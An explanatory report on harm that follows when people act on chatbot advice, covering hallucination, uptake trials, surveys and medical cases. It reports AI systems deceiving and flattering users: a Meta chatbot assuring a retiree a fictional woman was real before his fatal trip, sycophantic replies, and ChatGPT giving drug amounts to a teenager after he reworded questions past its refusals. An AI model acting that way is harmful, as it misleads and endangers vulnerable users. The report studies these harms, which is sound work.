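# Harm that follows when people act on AI advice outside the conversation

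## What happens between an AI's answer and a harm in the world?

Off-platform harm is harm that occurs outside an AI service, after someone has acted on an answer from it. For example, a person might ask which supplement to take, what number to call for the bank or whether to contest a will, and then come to harm by acting on the answer. The company behind the AI system usually never hears of it. The answers that matter here are AI advice, meaning answers that recommend, support or discourage something the user might do. Even a plain reply to a chemistry question is AI advice if the person reading it is deciding what to eat.

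Most such advice comes from chatbots, programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the characters that Meta runs inside Facebook Messenger. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow others. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the service predicts the words most likely to come next, that these are sometimes not the most accurate, and that users should therefore not rely on the output for facts.

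### Why the answers can be wrong

AI models make errors partly because of how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Most tests penalise an admission of uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains, and its guesses sound as plausible as its facts. Errors also come from training text, which may be out of date or contradict itself (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026). For example, a model trained before a helpline number changed may keep giving the old one. In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) checked more than 3,000 answers that four assistants of the time gave to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in 20%, including invented details and outdated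 information.

Incomplete answers are harder to spot, because every sentence in them may be true. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They picked out 15,555 conversations about health and used a Google model to score the safety of the replies. Most scored as safe, and roughly one in five as high-risk. One of the two researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, the main problem, or one of the problems, was that the replies left out a referral to a professional or played down how urgent the matter was. The study scored risk and did not follow users to see whether they came to harm.

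AI systems can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree too readily with the user or approve of what the user has done. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to training on human ratings, which can favour flattery over accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted that model more, rated its replies higher and were more likely to use it again. A company that relies on satisfaction scores to detect bad advice could therefore see those scores rise when the advice is bad.

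### What the company can record

A conversation's transcript is its stored record. OpenAI keeps the user's messages and uploaded files, data from connected services, the time of access, and the user's device and general location. If the user deletes a conversation, the company removes it within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it or has already stripped the user's identity from it for training.

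Hardly any of this extends to what the user does next, except in advertising. A shop that advertises in ChatGPT can install code on its website that reports purchases to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains that the company then tries to match each purchase to a click on an advertisement. OpenAI can learn this way that a sale followed a click, but not whether the buyer swallowed the product or what happened afterwards.

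Some users return and tell the chatbot how things went. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who regret acting on an answer have no particular reason to go back and report it, so the researchers treat their counts as a likely minimum.

### Five steps from answer to harm

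A pathway is the chain of steps from an AI's answer to a harm, including everyone the user deals with on the way. The fourth of its five steps is the intermediary, a person or service between the advice and the harm, such as a seller, bank, doctor or court.

| Step | What happens | Who could notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The chatbot's reply recommends, supports or discourages something | The company, by checking conversations automatically; a user who knows the subject | The company, by changing the reply or adding a warning or a question |
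| Belief | The user accepts the reply, or doubts it | The user; the company only if the user writes about it | The user, by checking; anyone the user asks |
| Act | The user buys, swallows, pays, sends, or stays at home | The user, family, people nearby | The same people |
| Intermediary | A seller, bank, doctor or court deals with the user | Its staff, who may not know that an AI played a part | Its staff, by refusing, delaying or asking why |
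| Harm | Someone suffers an injury, a loss or a broken relationship | The victim, and whoever treats or helps them | Nobody entirely; treatment or a refund can limit it |

Real cases vary more than the table shows. An act at home may involve no intermediary, while a fraud may involve several. A weaker belief in the advice also doesn't always prevent the act. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns people, as they chat, about risks in a chatbot's replies. In a conversation about faulty equipment, the warning largely worked. The participant questioned some suspiciously exact probabilities, and the chatbot's next reply presented them as rough priorities. In a conversation about investments, a participant who had already been warned about stock tips and personalised advice still gave a sum and a holding period and asked for an exact day-by-day trading plan.

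### The man who replaced his table salt

One medical case includes all five steps. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history who had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet.

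ChatGPT's answer is the least certain part of the story. The man told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They thought the reply had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning, but they never saw his transcript. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not what the man read, since replies vary and depend on earlier messages. Live Science's later retelling, *Diagnostic dilemma*, omits this uncertainty and states that the chatbot suggested the swap to him.

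As for belief, the case report does not mention him consulting a doctor, relative or friend before he started. The act was using sodium bromide in place of salt for three months. The intermediary was whoever sold it to him online, and the doctors do not record what the seller knew or asked. Bromide was once common in sedatives sold without prescription, and in the early twentieth century bromism, the poisoning it causes, may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. The US Food and Drug Administration ended its use in medicines between 1975 and 1989, but anyone can still order bromide compounds online.

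He ended up in an emergency department, where he said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He reported taking no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal, but his blood tests were abnormal. His chloride was 126 millimoles per litre, above the normal range of 98 to 108, which seemed odd in a man avoiding chloride. The anion gap, a check on whether the positive and negative charges in the blood roughly balance, was more informative. Doctors calculate it by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and the result is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21.

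A gap that far below zero suggests a false measurement. The hospital's chloride test also responds to bromide, a close chemical relative, so it had counted the bromide as chloride. The doctors ruled out aspirin-type drugs and abnormal blood fats, which can distort the figures in a similar way, and diagnosed bromism with the help of poison-control specialists. A dedicated test later measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

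Within a day of admission his paranoia had grown, he was seeing and hearing things, and he had tried to escape. The hospital held him involuntarily and gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He stayed three weeks and was still well without medication two weeks after discharge. He was also deficient in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate from an extremely restrictive diet, so the bromide, and therefore the advice, may not explain all of his illness.

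He explained the experiment, and ChatGPT's part in it, only after he had begun to recover. If he had said nothing, the hospital would still have found the bromide but would have had no reason to connect it with a chatbot. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

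### Six kinds of pathway

Some pathways differ from this one. The examples below are illustrations, except for the bromide case and the infant's case. The infant's case comes from the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied.

- A harmful act: a man eats sodium bromide for three months.
- Help not sought: someone with chest pain reads that it is probably a strained muscle and goes to bed.
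- Referral to a criminal: a traveller asks for an airline's telephone number, receives one that a fraudster has planted on the web, and reads out a card number to the person who answers.
- Harm to someone else: a parent receives advice against tuberculosis screening for an infant who has been near the disease.
- Many people acting alike: thousands of small investors ask the same question in the same week, receive the name of the same company, and all buy its shares.
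- An assistant that acts itself: an AI system with access to a user's travel bookings cancels the wrong flight.

The kinds overlap, and the infant case also belongs under help not sought. They differ mainly in where someone could notice the harm. False reassurance, advice that leads someone to delay or skip help they need, leaves little to see because the patient stays at home and never meets the doctor who might have intervened. When many people act alike, each transcript may look harmless by itself. An acting assistant, one connected to tools that let it send, buy, book or change things, can cause harm without the user first believing its answer, though its operator may then have a record of the act as well as the conversation.

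From the outside, Thongbue Wongbandue's death looked like the result of a referral to a criminal. He was 76, lived in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke some years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports on the transcript of about a thousand words that his family gave to Reuters. The chatbot proposed a meeting, gave him a New York street address and door code, and, when he repeatedly asked whether "Billie" was real, assured him that she was. A notice that AI generates the messages appeared at the top of the chat until the first few texts pushed it off the screen, but the letters "AI" remained in small type under the character's name.

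On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. His wife suspected that someone meant to lure him into the city and rob him. She argued with him, put their daughter on the telephone and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop his father from leaving and suggested a tracking tag. He set off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a university car park, and died after three days on life support. No one had planned to rob him, and the woman he had set out to meet because of the conversation did not exist. His family saw him preparing to leave but did not know about the conversation until they opened his phone the next day. Meta, which ran the chat service, had no part in the attempts to stop him and declined to comment on the death. His daughter believes he would probably have stayed at home if the replies had not insisted that the woman was real.

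### A wrong answer is not yet a harm

Most wrong answers are never acted on. Many concern matters the reader would usually do nothing about, such as a minister's resignation. Other errors go no further because the reader doesn't believe them. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students in the United States, nearly all of them regular users, and describe people who run into errors, get into the habit of checking, and keep using the tools. Graduate students check claims as part of their work, though, and other users, such as a frightened parent, may not. Even so, *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 10% reported that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them.

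A correct answer can also lead to harm. If the man with the sodium bromide read that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning, the information was correct, but he poisoned himself by acting on it. Fasting and heavy lifting carry little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. To measure how often such differences matter, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored 5,657 of their conversations twice, the second time with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were rated high-risk once the profile was included. The largest change was in fitness and lifestyle coaching, which had seemed among the safest subjects. Its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. These proportions do not apply to all users, because the users studied had revealed something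 about their health and their conversations were riskier than average to begin with. In the high-risk cases the researchers read, the user had usually already told ChatGPT about the relevant health problem, such as an ulcer or recent surgery.

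## How often do people act on AI advice, and how many say it harmed them?

How much harm AI advice causes outside the conversation depends partly on uptake, the share of people who act on the advice they receive. Researchers have measured uptake by having people talk with chatbots, then either asking them weeks later what they did or recording a decision they made right after the conversation. Pollsters have asked the public directly whether a chatbot's advice has ever harmed them.

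### Three in four said they followed the advice

The most direct evidence on how often people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For the trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through a website that pays people to take part in research. In July 2025 each participant picked a subject (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, at the time one of the most popular models behind ChatGPT.

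This was a randomised trial, meaning that chance decided which version of the chatbot each person used, so later differences between the groups should come from the version. There were nine versions. Eight of them discussed the participant's own problem, and these eight covered every combination of three settings:

- instructions that stressed safety, or only minimal ones
- concrete steps, or general advice
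- access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, or no access

In the ninth version, the control, the chatbot talked about the participant's hobbies or interests. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of the participants reported whether they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Chatbots also make suggestions when discussing hobbies, such as a game to try.

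Of the three settings, only access to personal information made a detectable difference, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight percentage points. The safety instructions had no detectable effect. People who had talked about health followed the advice more often (73.0%) than people who had talked about careers (64.8%). Religious believers, younger people, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were also more likely to follow it.

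Luettgau and colleagues had an AI model rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by its consequences, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. When the problem was very severe, 62% said so. They conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to what is at stake.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The estimate suggested that people were less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and its plausible range only just included zero. Participants also chose what to talk about instead of being randomly assigned higher or lower stakes, and most raised fairly minor problems. The trial therefore offers little evidence about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to stop taking a heart medicine.

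Discussing a problem brought no lasting gain in well-being over discussing hobbies. The researchers measured well-being with a single score combining several health and mood questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies, but the gap had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

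The trial also found no sign of harm. In every group, roughly 6–8% of people got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety. But this was one conversation, with the worst replies filtered out, and a trial of this size cannot detect rare events. If advice seriously injured one person in 10,000, there would probably be no cases among the roughly 1,950 people who discussed a problem and came back.

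### What "I followed it" can mean

The participants reported on themselves, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The measure was also yes or no, so if a chatbot suggested a daily walk, a talk with the manager and a doctor's appointment, someone who only went for the walk could honestly answer yes.

A yes also doesn't show what the person would have done if the AI had given different advice or none. If a woman already meant to ring her sister, and does so after a chatbot recommends it, she has followed the advice, though it may have changed nothing. The 16-point difference between 75.6% and the hobby group's 59.5% is not the share of people whose behaviour the AI changed, because the two groups had different kinds of conversation, with different advice about different things.

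To measure that share, researchers need a comparison group that decides without advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included such a group. About 150 of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with a human adviser, and some decided without advice.

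| Adviser | Average donation out of £97 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they do not prove that advice has no effect. When AI advice was compared with no advice, the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it made some, which is only weak evidence of no effect. A real drop of a few pounds remains possible.

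The AI lacked influence even though participants rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about 525 words per conversation to their 65. It affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers gave the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their point of view.

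This result is compatible with the 75.6% in the British trial, because a man who already meant to give £30, read that £30 was reasonable and gave it could truthfully say that he followed the advice. Factual advice may well have more influence. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but someone who asks for an airline's phone number doesn't know it and will probably dial the one that appears.

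Agreeing with a bad plan can also cause harm. For example, a reply that questioned the bromide patient's plan to cut out chloride might have stopped him.

### From arranged conversations to ordinary use

Both experiments ensured that a conversation on the chosen subject took place. In ordinary use, it may never happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference that makes. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

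For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

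Much of the gap arose because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users had encountered the argument, so the researchers gave everyone's chatbot an economic news story and some suggested questions about money. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Those who did changed their views little, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a quiet conversation and 212 in the open one.

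The experiment concerned opinions rather than actions, and the users had not asked for the argument. Someone who asks a chatbot what to take for a headache has already raised the subject, so the tenfold gap does not mean that people follow requested advice at a tenth of the 75% rate. But multiplying a rate from an arranged conversation by the number of chatbot users would not give a sound estimate of harm, because the estimate also needs to include how often people ask.

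People also ordinarily use a chatbot over more than one session, and it may keep information about them. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Their paper, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), compares three versions of the chatbot: one with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier conversations and one with a profile from a long questionnaire.

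After the first day, people with either personalised version reported lower uptake of the advice than people with the plain version. Uptake then rose in all three groups, fastest in the group with the questionnaire profile. The fitted trend suggests that this group had closed about half of its gap with the plain version by the fifth day. The British trial had found that personalisation slightly increased uptake.

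The two studies may disagree because Akbulut and colleagues asked about uptake straight after each conversation, while the British researchers asked weeks later what people had done. The version with summaries had no stored information on the first day, so personal information cannot explain its poor start. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may have put people off. It is therefore unclear whether personal information makes people more likely to act on advice. There is better evidence that uptake rises with repeated use, at least when it is measured by what people say they will accept.

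After the five days, people who used the plain version or the one with summaries reported feeling less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those who used the version with the questionnaire profile did not. Every group used a chatbot, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the conversations caused. If the effect is real, the people who use AI advice most would be missing out on second opinions that could catch mistakes.

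### How many ask about health, and how many then see nobody

The best figures on how often people ask AI for advice are for health. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, designed and analysed a survey of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, including 29% who asked about physical health and 16% who asked about mental health.

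West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which reports research from its joint centre with the pollster Gallup, gives a lower figure of one in four adults, or more than 66 million people. More than half of recent users said they turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor, so many of them use it in addition to medical care.

Some people do not follow up with a doctor or other professional after asking AI about their health. In the KFF survey, this was true of 42% of those who had asked about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health. These groups make up about 12% and 9% of all adults, but they overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

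Many of these people may not have needed a doctor, and others may not have had access to one. Among people who used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of care as a major reason and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Without AI, they may have had no advice.

The KFF question does not establish whether the chatbot's answer kept anyone from seeking medical care. King's College London and the polling company Focaldata asked about that in a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults. The King's report, *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), found that 15% of respondents said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another part of the National Health Service.

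The researchers then asked the 866 people who had used AI for health whether they had ever decided against seeking professional advice "because of something an AI chatbot said". Yes was the answer for 21% of them, which is about 182 people, or roughly 9% of everyone surveyed.

This is the closest any of the surveys comes to counting false reassurance, but it also includes correct reassurance. A chatbot that persuades someone with a mild cold to stay at home has done no harm and may have saved an appointment. King's College London points out that nobody can know which cases were minor without a clinician's involvement. Of the same group, 76% also said that a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

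In a later KFF poll, most people who used social media or AI for health information were confident that they could tell true from false, and few checked the information with a doctor or another source. This gives little reason to rely on people making up for weak advice by checking it elsewhere.

### How many say it harmed them

Three surveys have asked the general public about harm from AI advice. The pollster Opinium ran the newest for Uswitch, a British price-comparison service. An earlier one appears in *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), a study for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators. The pollster Abacus Data ran the third for the Canadian Medical Association (CMA), which represents doctors, and Canadian Healthcare Technology reported the results in *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026).

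| Survey | Date | People behind the result | What they reported | Result | Who commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uswitch | 17–21 July 2026 | 837 UK adults who had turned to AI for advice | Advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem" | 23% | Uswitch |
| DRCF | January 2025 | 1,433 UK users who had noticed a problem with AI output | Whether the problem had "ever caused any harm to you or others" | 11% | The regulators' forum |
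| CMA | 3–13 November 2025 | 5,000 Canadians | A bad reaction or negative effect on health | "Five times" as likely among those who followed AI advice | The CMA |

The Uswitch survey produced the largest headline figure, an estimate that wrong advice had harmed more than five million people in Britain, 1.3 million of them financially. Opinium questioned 2,000 adults, so each one represents about 27,500 of the country's 55 million adults. Of the 837 who had asked AI for advice, 23% (about 193 people) reported a real problem. A quarter of those, about 48 people, said they had lost money. Multiplying 48 by 27,500 gives 1.3 million.

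Scaling up a sample like this is a valid method, but 48 people are too few for a precise national figure. Even if the 2,000 had been a random sample, the true number could plausibly be between about 1 million and 1.7 million. An online panel is not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The published results also don't include the sums lost, so a wasted £10 subscription and a lost pension could both count.

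"Harmed" is a broad term here too. Among people who reported harm, the most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). These percentages add up to 100, which suggests that each person named one problem. If so, about 16% of the advice-seekers reported something worse than embarrassment or upset. The question was whether this had ever happened, so someone who had one bad result from a thousand chatbot questions counts as harmed. The figure is therefore not a yearly rate or the chance that any one piece of advice causes harm.

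The regulators' survey gives a lower figure. Its 11% is a share of only the 1,433 people who had noticed a problem with an AI tool's output. That is about 158 people, or about 8% of all 2,037 users in the survey. The text of the DRCF report wrongly states that 70% of users had noticed no problem, but its own figures show that about 70% had noticed one.

Some of the harms it describes, such as offensive language or getting caught using AI for a university essay, have little to do with advice. Others, such as falling for a scam, are more relevant. The British figures of 8% and 23% may differ because of the wording, the people asked or the year and a half between the surveys, so we can't conclude from them that harm has grown.

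The Canadian figure is even harder to interpret. A fivefold difference could mean 5% versus 1% or 50% versus 10%, and the CMA's announcement gives neither percentage. Without those percentages, the figure can't support the headline that self-care with AI "often leads to harm", because something can be five times as likely and still rare. It is also unclear whether the advice caused the difference.

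Global News' *Using AI for medical advice can cause you harm, Canadian doctors warn* reports self-reported harm, and the survey has no margin of error because its online sample was not truly random. The article also discloses that the CMA funds health coverage through a partnership with The Canadian Press, a news agency, but does not control what the agency publishes.

Self-reports can overcount or undercount harm. People may blame a chatbot for an illness or a loss that would have happened anyway. Others never find out that the advice was wrong. For example, someone who delayed seeing a doctor because of a chatbot may attribute a late diagnosis to bad luck. Surveys also miss people who died after following the advice.

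Doctors may notice harm that patients miss. In an April 2026 CMA survey of 645 doctors, 97% said they had stepped in to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet, according to CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many patients were harmed by AI advice, because it includes any doctor who stepped in even once and covers information from all online sources.

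## How does health advice from an AI lead to injury, and what does it do to care overall?

Surveys can count the people who report harm from AI advice, but they reveal little about how it happened. A chatbot can contribute to an injury by reassuring someone who needs a doctor, coaching someone through a risky habit, or discouraging someone from following a doctor's treatment plan. Two American cases from 2025 involve all three. Such cases can't show whether AI advice makes medical care better or worse overall, because people don't sue when the advice is correct. Trials can partly answer that question, and one followed thousands of real visits to a hospital in China.

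### False reassurance: Scott Winters

In 2025, Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, asked ChatGPT about recurring dizzy spells. In July 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the replies. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, recommended that he limit his movement and stay at home. He alleges that when he later asked about tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT replied that it was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs), which he says nearly killed him.

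Such clots usually form in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis and then travel to the lungs, and sitting or lying still for long periods makes them more likely. Winters alleges that his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused his. If so, the advice to stay at home and keep still may have helped the clot form, and the later reply about his groin may have discouraged him from getting help. That reply delayed his care by a day at most, though a day can matter with an embolism, and the earlier advice had more time to harm him.

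Winters also alleges that ChatGPT's early replies included reminders to consult a medical professional, which later stopped. He says that over the same months ChatGPT gave him holistic treatment plans and used the language of Christian ministry, with lines such as "Even this is under God's watch".

This account comes from a court filing and gives only Winters's side. In April 2025 OpenAI released, then withdrew, an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable and flattering. That makes the replies he describes more plausible, but it doesn't prove that he received them or that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that blaming a person's medical decisions entirely on chatbots "oversimplifies" the matter.

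### Coaching a risky habit: Sam Nelson

The evidence on Sam Nelson is much fuller, because his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (SFGATE, 2026) follows them over 18 months. In November 2023 Nelson, then 18, asked how much of a widely sold painkiller would get him high without an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and referred him to a health professional. He wrote back, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the page.

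Later ChatGPT answered him, often after he presented his questions as theoretical or reworded them. Once, it warned him that a high dose of one drug was unsafe with another. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and after a short exchange it gave him specific instructions. In other replies it recommended quantities and playlists, and in one it praised his plan to take more next time as a sign of good instincts about reducing harm.

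It is unclear exactly why ChatGPT stopped refusing. OpenAI has written that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT can also adapt its replies to a user's earlier conversations, and by the time Nelson died his stored history was full. The version he used also did poorly on OpenAI's own health tests, scoring 32% on realistic conversations and 0% on hard ones.

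Two weeks before Nelson's death, a friend typed a message for him reporting an enormous overdose. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But the conversation went on for another ten hours, and the later replies mixed warnings with practical tips. Nelson asked about blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT replied that what he was feeling was normal and would probably pass. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that the blurring could have meant Nelson's nervous system was beginning to shut down. Smolin would not have answered the question without discussing the dangers.

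On 30 May 2025 he and his mother visited a clinic, which gave him a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. Shortly after midnight he asked ChatGPT whether one drug could relieve the nausea that another was causing. The reply warned that taking both was dangerous and that he should not take the second if he had been drinking, but it also recommended an amount. His mother found him that afternoon, but paramedics could not revive him, and he died at 19. The toxicology report showed a fatal combination of substances, including alcohol, that had probably stopped his breathing.

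The logs show what ChatGPT wrote and the toxicology report shows how Nelson died, but it remains unclear how much ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death. He had drunk alcohol, contrary to ChatGPT's last reply, and he may have taken a stronger relative of one of the drugs. He was also interested in drugs before ChatGPT helped him with them. Turner-Scott accepts that taking them was his choice, but she believes that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him a false sense of security. The logs partly support this, since he asked many of his questions to avoid an overdose. A flat refusal would not have given him an amount to take, but ChatGPT gave him a warning followed by an amount, so he had to decide which part of the reply to act on.

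The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* (2026), an entry in a public collection of reported AI harms, describes ChatGPT's role as alleged. Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. The company called the death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, and to encourage people to seek real-world support.

### Advice against a doctor's plan

The third mechanism also appears in Winters's lawsuit. After the embolism, his doctors recommended a rehabilitation programme, but he alleges that ChatGPT urged him to avoid it and stay at home. Reuters does not report whether he followed that advice or whether missing the programme harmed him.

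This is weaker evidence than a confirmed case of someone who fell ill after a chatbot led them to stop a prescribed medicine. Such a case would be hard to recognise. If a patient with epilepsy stops taking tablets and has a seizure, the seizure looks like a normal result of the epilepsy, and the doctor may never learn that the patient had stopped, let alone why.

### Why a model can know the answer and its user still miss it

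The replies to Nelson and Winters were bad, or allegedly bad. People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they use a model that is capable of giving the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

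Participants were randomly assigned to use either an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for the people without a chatbot as for those using one.

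The chatbots made no detectable difference to people's choice of response. Across all the groups, people chose correctly only 43% of the time, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose a response that wasn't urgent enough. Even alone, the models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so they were much better at identifying what might be wrong with a patient than what the patient should do.

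Much of the loss happened in two stages. First, users gave the models less information than the full scenario contained. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, but these models did not reliably ask.

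The second stage came after the model had answered. On average, it suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant trusted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other the correct advice to seek emergency care.

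The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe symptoms more fully, or less clearly. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. But poor communication can't explain every case. If Winters's account is accurate, he had been discussing his diagnoses and test results with ChatGPT for months, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the reply about his groin.

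Companies could miss this kind of failure in testing. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how real people would do. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

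### Do newer models judge urgency better?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency.

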